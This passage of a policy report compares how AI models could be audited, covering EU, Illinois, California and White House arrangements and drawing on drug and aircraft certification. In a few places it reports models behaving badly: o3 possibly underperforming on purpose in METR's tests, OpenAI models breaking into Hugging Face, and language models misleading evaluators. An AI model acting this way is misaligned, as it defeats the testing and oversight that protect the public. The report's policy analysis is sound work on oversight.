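AB 1405 regulates a broader group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines covered audits as checks of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate an auditor, remove it from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

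Legislators relaxed one of the independence rules before passing AB 1405. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law includes a general ban on conflicts of interest, but it forbids auditors to seek or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply to the company as soon as they finish.

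Illinois will require audits, but it appears to leave providers to find a suitable auditor themselves. California will vet auditors, but its laws do not require providers to use them. A provider that needs an audit in Illinois might well choose an organisation that California has designated, since this would help to show that the auditor is competent.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team that verifies them, an outside assessment, and oversight by an independent board committee.

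Each company works with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", which means as the company itself intended. A company could satisfy this wording with an audit of its procedures, tests of its models, or both.

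Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The outside auditor reports to the board committee, which must ensure that the company fixes any problems. The quoted commitments do not mention a report to the government or the public, or how often the assessment should take place. Outsiders may learn of a serious fault found by the auditor only if the company tells them. The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

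### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who needs an outside check | How often | Who does it | Against what criteria | Access | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Very large platforms and search engines | At least yearly | Independent firm chosen by the company | Duties in the Act and its codes | All relevant data and premises | Response within a month; Commission may investigate and fine |
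| Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk, with two exceptions | As part of a model's risk assessment | Qualified evaluator chosen by the provider | Provider's own limits on acceptable risk | Adequate access, information and time | Provider decides; AI Office sees the report |
| Illinois SB 315 | Providers of the most advanced models with revenue above $500 million | Yearly from 2028 | Independent auditor hired by the provider | The act's rules on the provider's framework | All necessary materials | Publication; attorney general may seek penalties for violations |
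| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | No set interval | Designated organisation or registered auditor | For covered audits, controls needed to comply with state law | No right of access in SB 813 | No automatic consequence; may count in court |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | No set interval | Auditor or evaluator working with the company | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Not specified | Board committee ensures a remedy |

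Only two of the five, Article 37 and the Illinois act, mandate private audits. Neither requires the auditor to measure how dangerous a model is. The Code of Practice provides for such measurements, but providers can choose not to sign it.

### Are there enough qualified auditors?

A common objection to compulsory audits is that too few people are qualified to perform them. How serious this is depends on the auditor's task. Checking a company's records against its promises resembles work that accounting firms already do. The first platform audits under Article 37 appeared in late 2024, and Deloitte, EY and KPMG were among the firms that conducted them. California also expects accountants to enter the market, since AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements. Illinois has left about 18 months between the signing of its act and the first audits, which gives firms time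 to recruit.

Quality could be a bigger problem than numbers for this kind of audit. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce said at a hearing on AB 1405 that the bill was premature because no objective standards existed for judging an AI auditor's work. It warned that a registry without such standards would encourage audits of questionable quality. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but the AI Office's unfinished scoring system suggests that its concern has some merit.

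The shortage is more serious for tests of the models themselves. The 20 organisations that the AI Office selected for its workshop give a rough idea of the supply. The selection was not a census of evaluators, and the Office also considered contributions to debates on AI governance, so some capable evaluators may be missing and some participants may have few staff to spare.

About ten providers received the Office's safety questions in August 2026. The Code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If each provider releases two models a year that need outside tests for all four risks, they would need 80 evaluations a year, or four from each of the 20 organisations. That seems feasible, but only if the work is spread evenly. An organisation that specialises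 in cyberattacks cannot take over an evaluation of biological risks, and several providers may want the same specialists in the same month.

Evaluators also need computing resources and access, which they often get from the company they are examining. METR used about $400,000 worth of API credits to investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and METR used a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. An incident investigation may cost more than an ordinary evaluation, but a small organisation could hardly pay such a bill itself. It is difficult to call an evaluator financially independent if its work depends on gifts from the provider.

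A regulator that appointed its own experts would face the same shortage, because it would have to recruit from much the same group. The two systems could even interfere with each other. The Commission has to weigh an expert's recent contracts with providers, so an organisation that evaluates models for several signatories under Appendix 3.5 may find it harder to work for the Commission afterwards.

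The AI Office faces a similar difficulty with its scoring system. Strict requirements would keep out evaluators who are inexperienced or too close to a provider, but they would also make it easier for a signatory to claim that it could find nobody qualified. The Office could check such claims more easily if it published a list of evaluators that meet its standard. A provider claiming the exception would then have to show that it had approached the listed evaluators and that none was available.

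## Deciding which tests the state should run itself

A regulator that recruits from the same small pool of specialists as the companies it supervises cannot test everything, so it must choose which tests to run itself. Neither Article 92 nor the Illinois act sets out which kinds of test suit which kind of tester. Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, while Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would leave most of the work to private auditors and have governments supervise them.

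### Scoring nine existing regimes

Stein and colleagues began with what governments already do. Eight of their nine cases are American, and the ninth is the EU's yearly audit of online platforms. They rated each regime low, medium or high on seven factors, using stand-ins for things that are hard to measure directly. Four of the factors make up what they call criticality:

- Harm to outsiders, based on the likelihood and impact of a related accident in the UK's National Risk Register.
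- Uncertainty about the risk, based on the length of the relevant international standards and the share still being drafted.
- Cost of verification, based on how invasive the test is. A simulation counts as low and a trial under real conditions as high.
- Sensitivity of the information, based on the strictest official rules about who may see it.

The other three are market concentration, the rarity of the auditor's skills (judged by salaries) and public attention (judged by Google News results). Each regime's score is the average of its seven ratings, with low counted as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3. Aircraft certification received three highs and four mediums, so its score is (3 × 3 + 4 × 2) / 7, or 2.43. The study then ranked the regimes by how much the public authority takes part in developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it.

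| Regime | Score | Rank for public involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 1 |
| Aircraft certification | 2.43 | 2 |
| Medical software | 2.29 | 3 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | 4 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | 6 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | 7 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | 8 |
| Credit ratings | 1.50 | 9 |

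The two columns agree closely, but criticality alone doesn't explain the ranking. Radio devices, defence contractors and online platforms all average 1.75 on the four criticality factors, but the authorities are much less involved with radio devices than with platforms. Market concentration explains the difference, because a few companies run the largest platforms, while so many make radio devices that no authority could test every device. Only a small number of companies develop the most advanced AI models, which is an argument for public testing however dangerous one thinks the models are.

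### From the scores to three steps

From these cases, Stein and colleagues derived three steps for deciding who should carry out a particular check.

1. **Criticality.** If the possible harm is severe, the risk uncertain, verification costly or the information sensitive, the tester should be a public body or an expert it appoints. An auditor chosen by the company is acceptable only if the risk is well understood and the test is standardised.
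2. **Efficiency.** The policymaker asks who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them quickly. A large number of routine checks favours private firms, provided that they don't need sensitive information.
3. **Suitable auditors.** The policymaker picks the type of tester whose strengths match the answers to the first two steps.

For AI, they conclude that public bodies should join directly in model tests that need gray-box or white-box access, involve sensitive information, and concern critical risks such as those to national security. Officials, appointed experts and senior company staff could form a joint team. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this. Private firms could do governance audits, most security audits and simple benchmark tests, with a public body accrediting the firms and setting standards.

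It is less clear who should run a test that meets only some of these conditions, such as one in which biologists examine a dangerous model through its ordinary inputs and outputs. The study's summary recommends public involvement in safety-critical tests, "especially" those with deeper access, so deeper access seems to strengthen the case for public testing without being strictly required.

Recent experiments also suggest that auditors need deep access more for some tasks than for others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, number of queries and access to the model being audited. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, but access to the model's internal workings was decisive in detecting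 whether a developer had swapped its real answer for another. In detecting lies by language models, access to one internal layer accounted for most of the improvement.

The fairness and manipulation experiments used small models built for the purpose, and the lie detection experiments used four openly available language models. None of the experiments tested for dangerous capabilities. Still, the results support giving testers deep access when they have reason to suspect manipulation, but they give less support to a rule that sorts all tests by depth of access.

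### How much the nine cases can prove

Stein and colleagues say they did not measure whether the regimes work or establish why they differ. They assume that a regime will usually be effective if the auditor's characteristics suit the conditions in the industry. Without this assumption, the study shows only where governments have chosen to be involved, which is weaker evidence of where they should be. They acknowledge that politics, accidents and the skills a particular department happened to have also shaped these choices.

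Some of the ratings are also questionable. For harm to outsiders, the study gives medical software and online platforms the same impact ("limited") and the same likelihood (1 to 5 per cent), but rates medical software high and platforms low. If medical software were also rated low, its score would fall from 2.29 to 2.00, the same as platforms. The study treats longer standards as a sign of uncertainty, though they could also show that engineers understand a risk well. And because it takes the cost of verification from the existing audit rules, that factor partly reflects the arrangements it is supposed to explain.

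The ranking also measures whether an authority takes part in a step, so it is a poor guide to who does most of the work. Online platforms rank fourth of nine for public involvement, although EU law requires each platform to hire its own auditor. A system of mandated private audits can therefore rank high, as long as the authority keeps strong powers of its own.

The biggest difficulty is AI's score, for which the paper gives a range of 1.7 to 2.86. A score of 1.7 would place AI between credit ratings and power grids, where private parties do much of the checking, while 2.86 would place it above nuclear cybersecurity. Someone who already believes AI could cause a catastrophe will get a recommendation for public testing from this method, but someone who doubts it may not. The three steps help make such disagreements visible but cannot settle them.

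### The case for private auditors under public supervision

Brundage and colleagues credit the UK and US institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release, but they object to relying mainly on governments for testing. They argue that most governments have trouble hiring and keeping enough experts, and cannot adapt to new kinds of models as fast as the companies that build them. They cite no figures or studies for this in the passage, although the difficulty is familiar.

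Advocates of private audits also argue that a single institution would control too much of the oversight if governments did most of the auditing, since governments already regulate AI, enforce the rules and set national security policy. Private auditors have different incentives and fail in different ways, so giving them the work spreads the risk.

The resulting system would resemble the audit of company accounts. Private auditors would do the checking, while public authorities would decide who is competent and independent enough to audit and would punish negligent work. The proposal also includes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards.

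Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of audit, which grow more thorough as people need more certainty. At the lowest, a small team spends a few weeks on one system and relies largely on what the company says. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that this costs $300,000 to $600,000. At the next level, auditors spend months collecting direct evidence, for $1 million or more. At the highest, auditors should be able to detect deliberate deception by a company with ample resources. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet achievable, and they concede that the highest would probably need government involvement, partly for access to national security information.

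Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so their employers could gain from a larger market for audits. This is a reason to look for independent support for the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The two camps also overlap, since Robert Trager of the University of Oxford is an author of both papers. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes, however, that being listed does not mean agreeing with every claim in it.

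### What each side could answer

A defender of public testing could reply that it should come first because governments gain expertise by testing, and that expertise makes good private auditing possible later. An authority that has never tested a model will find it hard to tell a careful private audit from a superficial one. Private firms may also keep what they learn to themselves, as oil companies did with their research on climate change. Stein and colleagues found that authorities in aviation, healthcare and nuclear cybersecurity learned from continued access to information, which allowed them to write clearer standards and, over time, leave more of the auditing to private firms.

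Payment is another weak point in the private system. Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies choose their auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries, and they called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors. They also want to limit how much an auditor depends on any one client. In other fields, a single client can typically provide no more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for developers of advanced AI would need at least ten clients paying equal fees to stay within 10 per cent. Judging by the AI Office's safety questions, there are only about ten such developers, so the auditor would have to work for practically all of them. Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of clients.

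Supporters of private auditing also have good replies. Nuclear plants and aircraft change more slowly than AI models, which companies may update every few weeks. An audit can become misleading within days, and a small government team may not be able to keep repeating it. Under the three-step logic, private help also becomes necessary as the number of audits grows. If every significant update needs a new test, even a few providers could create more work than a public body can handle.

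One argument for private audits is that sensitive information does not have to stay with the state. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which a separate team may study confidential files in a closed environment without passing them on. A law could give private auditors similar access to a model. Voluntary arrangements have given outsiders less access. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. These limits are a reason to create a legal right of access, which a legislature could grant to officials or private auditors.

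The argument about concentrated power is harder to assess. Even with several auditors competing, each model gets only one check if its provider hires only one auditor. A public body that tests the most dangerous models would still leave governance audits and most security audits to private auditors. But if that body missed a danger, nobody else might have enough access to notice it. The argument is stronger against giving the state a monopoly on deep testing than against letting it test at all.

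### Tests that draw on secret information

Some weapons-related tests may need knowledge that a private auditor cannot lawfully hold. If a model explains how to get past a technical obstacle in building a weapon, a scientist who knows only the published research may be unable to say whether the method would work. A government laboratory may have classified results that answer the question, in which case the test's answer key could itself be classified.

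Both sides accept part of this argument. Stein and colleagues consider a public body more trustworthy with evidence that affects national security, and say that private auditors may need security clearances. Brundage and colleagues warn that even the questions and answers in a biosecurity test may be too dangerous to publish widely, and that export controls can restrict what foreign nationals may see. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected government institutes to concentrate on national security, including tests for biological and nuclear risks. But none of them describes an actual test that private auditors had to abandon because they lacked classified information, so it is hard to tell how many tests the argument covers.

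Governments can sometimes use private testers even when a test involves secret information. They can give security clearances to selected experts, or have officials write the secret questions and judge the answers while a private team runs the rest. Of the nine regimes, the one for defence contractors' cybersecurity covers some of the most sensitive information, yet the authority takes part in only two of the three steps.

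The argument also favours those public bodies that have access to the secrets. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the AI Office may depend on national governments to share what they know or to lend it cleared experts. Without that help, a public test in Europe might use no more secret knowledge than a private one. Outsiders will be able to check very little of a classified test's result, whoever runs it.

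### Three checks worked through

Suppose a provider has a new model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The model needs to be tested for that danger, and someone needs to review how well the company protects it from theft and the company's risk procedures. The table applies the three steps to each check and adds the answer Brundage and colleagues would probably give.

| | Biological-weapons test | Security review | Review of risk procedures |
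|---|---|---|---|
| Is it critical? | Yes: severe and uncertain harm, costly tests, sensitive results | Partly: theft could be very harmful, but many methods are established | Less so: mostly documents and interviews, with known methods |
| Who can do it efficiently? | Few people; a public body could appoint outside biologists | Existing security firms | Existing audit firms |
| Who should do it, on Stein and colleagues' view? | Public staff and appointed experts | Private firm under public oversight, with exceptions for the most sensitive parts | Private firm under public oversight |
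| Who should do it, on Brundage and colleagues' view? | Accredited private auditor with specialist subcontractors; government joins if the test needs national security information | Private security firm, sharing its findings with the lead auditor | Accredited private auditor |

The two views differ mainly on the biological test, where the case for public involvement is stronger. A missed danger could harm many people who have no dealings with the company, there are few enough such models for a public body to handle, and nobody has yet solved the problem of auditors depending on the companies they check. But a public body gains little independence if it only runs a test that someone else has written. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied joint exercises by government AI institutes and classed the EU AI Office as a body that ran tests designed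 by others. The public body would therefore also have to design the biological test and judge the results. A private firm could still run a simple multiple-choice benchmark first to show whether the more expensive test is needed.

How much a private auditor can do in the security review depends on which attackers the AI company must withstand. Belfield describes a scale of five security levels developed by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at the third level can probably stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, but Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had reached it. A private auditor can find the weaknesses such attackers would exploit without secret knowledge. At the top of the scale, a company must withstand attacks by a foreign state. It may need help from its own country's intelligence agencies to do this, and a private review alone would be hard to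 trust.

Reviewing risk procedures is the easiest task to leave to private auditors, because outsiders can already do part of it from public documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' written policies against set criteria. It gave Anthropic 50 per cent for third-party replication of its tests, because the company promised to publish material about the tests but did not require anyone to repeat them.

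Even this review can affect the most critical test, because a company's procedures may determine when it looks for biological dangers and whom it tells. If the procedures set the threshold too high and the auditor accepts them, a public body that waits for the company's warning may never learn that it should have tested the model. The public body should therefore see the auditor's full report and be free to test a model that counts as safe under the company's procedures.

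## Drug approval, where the firm tests and the agency judges

A public body can help to design a test and judge the result while the company runs the test under supervision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides the work in roughly this way when it approves medicines. The company that wants to sell a drug, known as the sponsor, runs and pays for the trials, and the FDA seldom tests the drug itself. The agency's power comes from the rule that nobody may sell a new drug until the FDA has found the evidence good enough.

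### Why the company has to supply the evidence

In 1937 an American company, S.E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for throat infections. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether the product was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. After doctors reported deaths, a laboratory of the American Medical Association, a private body, ran the first toxicity test, according to *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a proposal for approving AI models in a similar way to drugs.

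Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and it gave the FDA 60 days to refuse. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress gave the agency 180 days and required clinical trials to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. Both laws left the testing to companies and gave the agency more power to judge it.

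### From the trial plan to the decision

A sponsor studies a compound's toxicity and dosage before giving it to people. To begin human trials, the sponsor submits an investigational new drug application, which the FDA has up to 30 days to review. The agency can object to the trial's design at this point, before there are any results. For example, if a sponsor plans to measure only whether patients feel better after a month, the FDA can ask it to count how many are still alive after a year.

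The trials run in phases, usually three before approval and a fourth afterwards. A phase can take from a few months to four years, and the larger trials involve thousands of patients. The sponsor uses the results of one phase to design the next, so it can't run them all at once.

The sponsor then sends the FDA a new drug application containing all its experimental results. A team of agency experts usually has six to ten months to decide. The reviewers work from the trial data as well as the sponsor's summary, so they can repeat the calculations and look for errors. They can also send inspectors. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, quoted in *Certified Safe*, write that the FDA can inspect companies' "data, processes and systems at will".

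Fierce Pharma's *FDA’s CRLs reveal critical errors in AstraZeneca’s Saphnelo data* describes two letters in which the FDA rejected drug applications without running its own trials. In AstraZeneca's application for a lupus treatment, the agency found "critical data quality issues" that affected the primary endpoint, the main result a trial is designed to measure. In GSK's application for a drug to treat chronic sinus inflammation with nasal polyps, it concluded that the trials did not provide adequate evidence.

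For difficult applications, the FDA also consults advisory committees of outside experts. They discuss whether to approve the drug and what risk information the label should include for doctors. The agency keeps monitoring a drug after approval and can add warnings or issue safety alerts if problems appear.

### The FDA and the AI Office compared

Stein and colleagues divide any outside check into three steps. In drug approval, the sponsor and the FDA develop the test together, the sponsor collects the evidence, and the FDA judges it. Under Article 92, the AI Office or its appointed experts can do all three.

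| | FDA review of a new drug | AI Office evaluation under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops the test | Sponsor, with comments from the agency | AI Office or appointed experts |
| Who collects the evidence | Sponsor; the agency can inspect | AI Office or appointed experts |
| Who judges it | Agency, sometimes after outside advice | AI Office and Commission |
| Which products it covers | Every new drug | Models that the Office chooses to evaluate |
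| Can the company sell in the meantime? | No | Yes, unless the Commission intervenes |
| Time allowed | Six or ten months for most reviews | Set case by case |

The FDA is therefore a poor precedent for officials who want to run tests themselves. The closest European counterpart to a drug company's trials is the provider's own evaluation under Article 55, which signatories of the Code of Practice describe in their Model Reports. But a drug company has to show the FDA its plan before testing and get permission before selling the drug, whereas an AI provider writes its own test plan and decides when to release the model. The AI Office has more control than the FDA over how evidence is collected, but less over test plans and release decisions.

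This division of labour also determines what kind of staff an authority needs. The FDA needs people who can criticise a trial, but it can leave the sponsor to recruit patients, arrange hospitals and pay most of the cost. An AI Office that worked the same way would need fewer engineers to run tests but just as many specialists who could recognise a bad test.

### Fees in return for deadlines

Reviewing trials run by drug firms still takes a lot of staff. The FDA's drug centre employed 1,041 people in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005 (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay et al., 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*). From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained more about how long the FDA took to approve drugs than about the drugs it rejected. Officials had reasons to be cautious, since the public is more likely to blame them for approving a harmful drug than for a delay.

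In 1991 the average review took 33 months, so the 180 days allowed by the 1962 law evidently put little pressure on the agency. Carpenter and colleagues treat the two decades before 1992 as a period without time constraints. They define a deadline as a target time combined with a penalty for missing it. By this definition, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 gave the FDA its first deadlines.

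Under the act, drug companies would pay fees that the FDA could spend on more reviewers, and in return the agency would review nine out of ten applications on time. It had six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments or treat conditions that have none, and 12 months for the rest, which Congress reduced to ten in 1997. The FDA could miss the deadline for an individual drug, but if it missed the overall target, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

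KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, citing figures from the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the average review time had fallen to 19 months by 2001. That is still far longer than the ten-month deadline, probably because the deadline applies to each decision, including rejections. A sponsor that has to do more work and apply again may wait much longer for approval. It is unclear from the figures how much of the improvement came from the deadlines, because the money for extra reviewers arrived at the same time. A legislature that copied only the deadlines might see much less improvement.

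### Did the deadlines let unsafe drugs through?

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of this question in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline than among drugs it had approved at other times.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also pointed out that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs approved at other times were a small and perhaps unusual comparison group.

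Carpenter acknowledged some of the errors and published revised figures, but he said that the FDA's records also contained mistakes and that his conclusion still held. In the revised data, 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 per cent chance of a severe safety problem, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying three or four could change the result considerably.

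The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues used more data and separated two questions. The first was whether deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. The researchers used 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate, for each month of review, how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still waiting. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the estimate for month six was about eight times that for month four and almost 12 times that for month eight. There was no such peak before 1992. For other drugs, the peak moved from month 12 to month 10 after Congress shortened the deadline. This shift would be hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

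The second question was whether the rush affected safety. Among 337 drugs, the study compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others. It accounted for the disease, the sponsor's experience, the year, whether the drug had priority, and how many drugs for the same condition already existed.

| Later event | Drugs approved just before a deadline, compared with others |
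|---|---|
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a label | 3.27 times the odds |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times the odds |
| Safety alerts (247 drugs) | About 70 per cent more |
| Sponsor stops selling a form of the drug | 1.54 times the odds; not statistically significant |

If five in every 100 drugs approved at other times later needed a black-box warning, the study's estimate would imply about 15 in every 100 among those approved just before a deadline. The estimates are imprecise, however, and for withdrawals the standard error is compatible with odds from about 1.5 to 32 times as high.

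Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the final stage of the review suffers most. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff said they had too little time to debate applications, and they and the inspectors both worried that labels were being rushed. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee. This may have been especially true of drugs approved at the last minute, but the difference was significant in only one of the study's two models.

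This study also drew objections. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found that the link with safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Neither side was disinterested, since Nardinelli had already taken part in the 2008 dispute on the FDA's side and Carpenter was defending a result he had published twice.

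The safety effect remains unproven because a difficult drug may both keep reviewers busy until the deadline and cause problems later, and no study of past approvals can rule this out completely. The objection in *Time Enough for Safety* concerns safety, and the effect on timing is much better supported. Anyone who ties an AI authority's budget to a deadline should therefore expect many decisions in the last few weeks before it. The authority could reduce the danger by letting its experts ask for more time when a test gives an unclear result. It could also record how close to the deadline it made each decision, so researchers could check whether the rushed ones turned out worse.

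### What a drug has and a model lacks

*Certified Safe* proposes that a US agency approve AI models twice, once before training and once before release. The rule would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the AI Act. The proposal takes most of its procedure from aircraft certification and some of its principles from drug approval. Before release, the agency would write a list of requirements, the company would plan a test for each, and officials would check the results.

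The analogy with drugs is weak partly because a drug has a fixed composition. A pill taken in five years will contain the same active ingredient as the pill in the trial, but a provider can change its AI model, connect it to new software or relax a safeguard at any time. Even an unchanged model can become more capable. When researchers discovered that language models solve harder problems if asked to write out their reasoning step by step, existing models improved without any new training. An approval based on tests from the week before would have relied on an underestimate of what those models could do.

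Drug trials also have agreed endpoints. Doctors may argue about how much a treatment should lower blood pressure, but they know how to measure it. For AI, *Certified Safe* calls for specific, testable requirements that together cover everything necessary for a safe release. These aims are in tension. A limit on a model's score on a social bias benchmark is specific and easy to check, but a model could meet it and still help with a cyberattack. A requirement that the model "must not enable serious crime" covers much more, but nobody knows which tests would prove that a model meets it. The proposal warns that a list of very specific requirements can give an illusion of safety, and suggests that early lists rely more on general principles.

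*Certified Safe* cites *An FDA for AI?* (2024) on the difficulty of drawing up a complete list. Carpenter, who also wrote the deadline studies, wrote that paper with Carson Ezell. Its subtitle refers to both the "pitfalls" and the "plausibility" of approving AI models in this way.

The third difference is that the FDA approves a drug for a defined use. In the GSK case, it judged whether the drug worked against one disease, in the kind of patient who had taken part in the trials. A general-purpose model has no such limits, and its provider can't list everything that hundreds of millions of users will ask of it. *Certified Safe* offers the partial substitute of approving a model for a category of deployment. A model that only trusted employees may use would face fewer requirements on bias than a public chatbot. This limits who can use the model but does little to limit what they use it for.

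A drug also can't underperform on purpose, but METR could not rule out that o3 had done so in its tests. Drug sponsors can manipulate their data, while an AI evaluator has to consider that both the company and the model might mislead it.

AI models are in some ways easier to test than drugs. Testers can put the same question to a model thousands of times in an afternoon, and can start again from an identical copy if something goes wrong. Training usually takes several months, and *Certified Safe* suggests that officials and the company could use that time to agree on the tests. They would not need the years that drug trials require.

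### What an AI regulator could borrow

An agency can comment on a planned test even if the product is still changing and the list of dangers is incomplete. Suppose a provider plans to use only multiple-choice questions to measure whether its model helps amateurs grow a dangerous virus. Officials could object that the questions test knowledge and leave out the practical advice an amateur would need. If they objected after the test, the provider would already have a reassuring result and a release date to defend. Articles 91 to 93 don't oblige providers to agree their test plans with the AI Office, so this would require a new law or a voluntary commitment.

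The right to raw data carries over to AI even more easily. A provider might report that its model succeeded in only 2 per cent of 1,000 attempts to break into a computer system. The rate could be this low because the model lacks the skill, because it refused to try, or because the testing software crashed. Officials could use the complete records of the attempts to find out which, without repeating the test. The AI Office can already request such records under Article 91 if it needs them to check compliance, and reading them would take far less computing power than a new evaluation. The office would still have to check that the provider hadn't left out unfavourable records. *Certified Safe* lists fraudulent reporting among the main difficulties of approving AI models, which is one reason the FDA's inspections matter as much as its right to data.

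Follow-up after approval is also useful, but it has to be faster for models than for drugs. Brundage and colleagues suggest that every audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they no longer apply. They would combine thorough periodic reviews, extra checks after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes most quickly. An approval could work the same way. For example, if a regulator approved a model without internet access, the approval would end the day the provider connected it to a browser.

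The ban on selling before approval is the hardest part of drug regulation to apply to AI. It gives the FDA much of its influence over companies, because a company that ignores the agency's comments on a trial may spend years on evidence that the agency then rejects. But a ban also requires officials to specify what evidence would be enough for approval. *Certified Safe* therefore treats better evaluation methods and a first set of release conditions as urgent work that must precede the approval system. A legislature could begin by requiring providers to submit their test plans and raw results, which would help officials learn which tests are reliable enough to base approval on.

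## Aircraft certification, where the authority delegates to the manufacturer

When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an airliner, it often lets the manufacturer's employees judge the evidence their company produces, a practice regulators call delegation. The FDA, by contrast, has its own reviewers judge the evidence a drug company produces. The FAA still issues the certificate, which an American aircraft type needs to enter service, but bases it largely on conclusions that company staff have reached on the agency's behalf.

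### From application to certificate

The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on the certification basis, the list of safety rules that the design must meet. A new design has to meet the latest rules, but a changed version of an older aircraft may keep older rules for the parts the change doesn't affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes a mixed basis for the 737 MAX. Some rules dated from 1967, when the FAA certified the first 737, some from 2012, when Boeing applied to certify the new version, and others from the years between.

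The two sides then agree on the means of compliance, which is how the manufacturer will prove that it meets each rule. For example, a laboratory test might show that a part is strong enough, or a simulator session might show that pilots can cope with a failure. The manufacturer describes these methods in certification plans and carries out the work. It also writes a safety assessment that classifies possible failures by their consequences, since failures with worse consequences have to be rarer.

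Someone acting for the FAA examines the evidence that the design meets each rule and makes a finding of compliance. The FAA also conducts flight tests. Once the findings are complete, the agency issues a type certificate for the design. Each aircraft built also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Boeing applied for the 737 MAX type certificate in June 2012 and received it in March 2017.

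### How the findings moved inside the company

The FAA has delegated findings for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers, either company employees or independent consultants, who kept in regular contact with an agency official. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the practice grew because the agency had limited staff, aircraft were becoming more complex, and the manufacturers' engineers knew the products best.

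In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization, which lets it authorise a whole company. An experienced company then appoints its own representatives with little FAA involvement. Boeing eventually had about 1,500 representatives. They now dealt with the agency's specialists through Boeing managers and advisers, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists received. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a representative with a concern had to try to resolve it inside the company first. Boeing's guidelines allowed direct contact with the FAA only to clarify a documented method of compliance.

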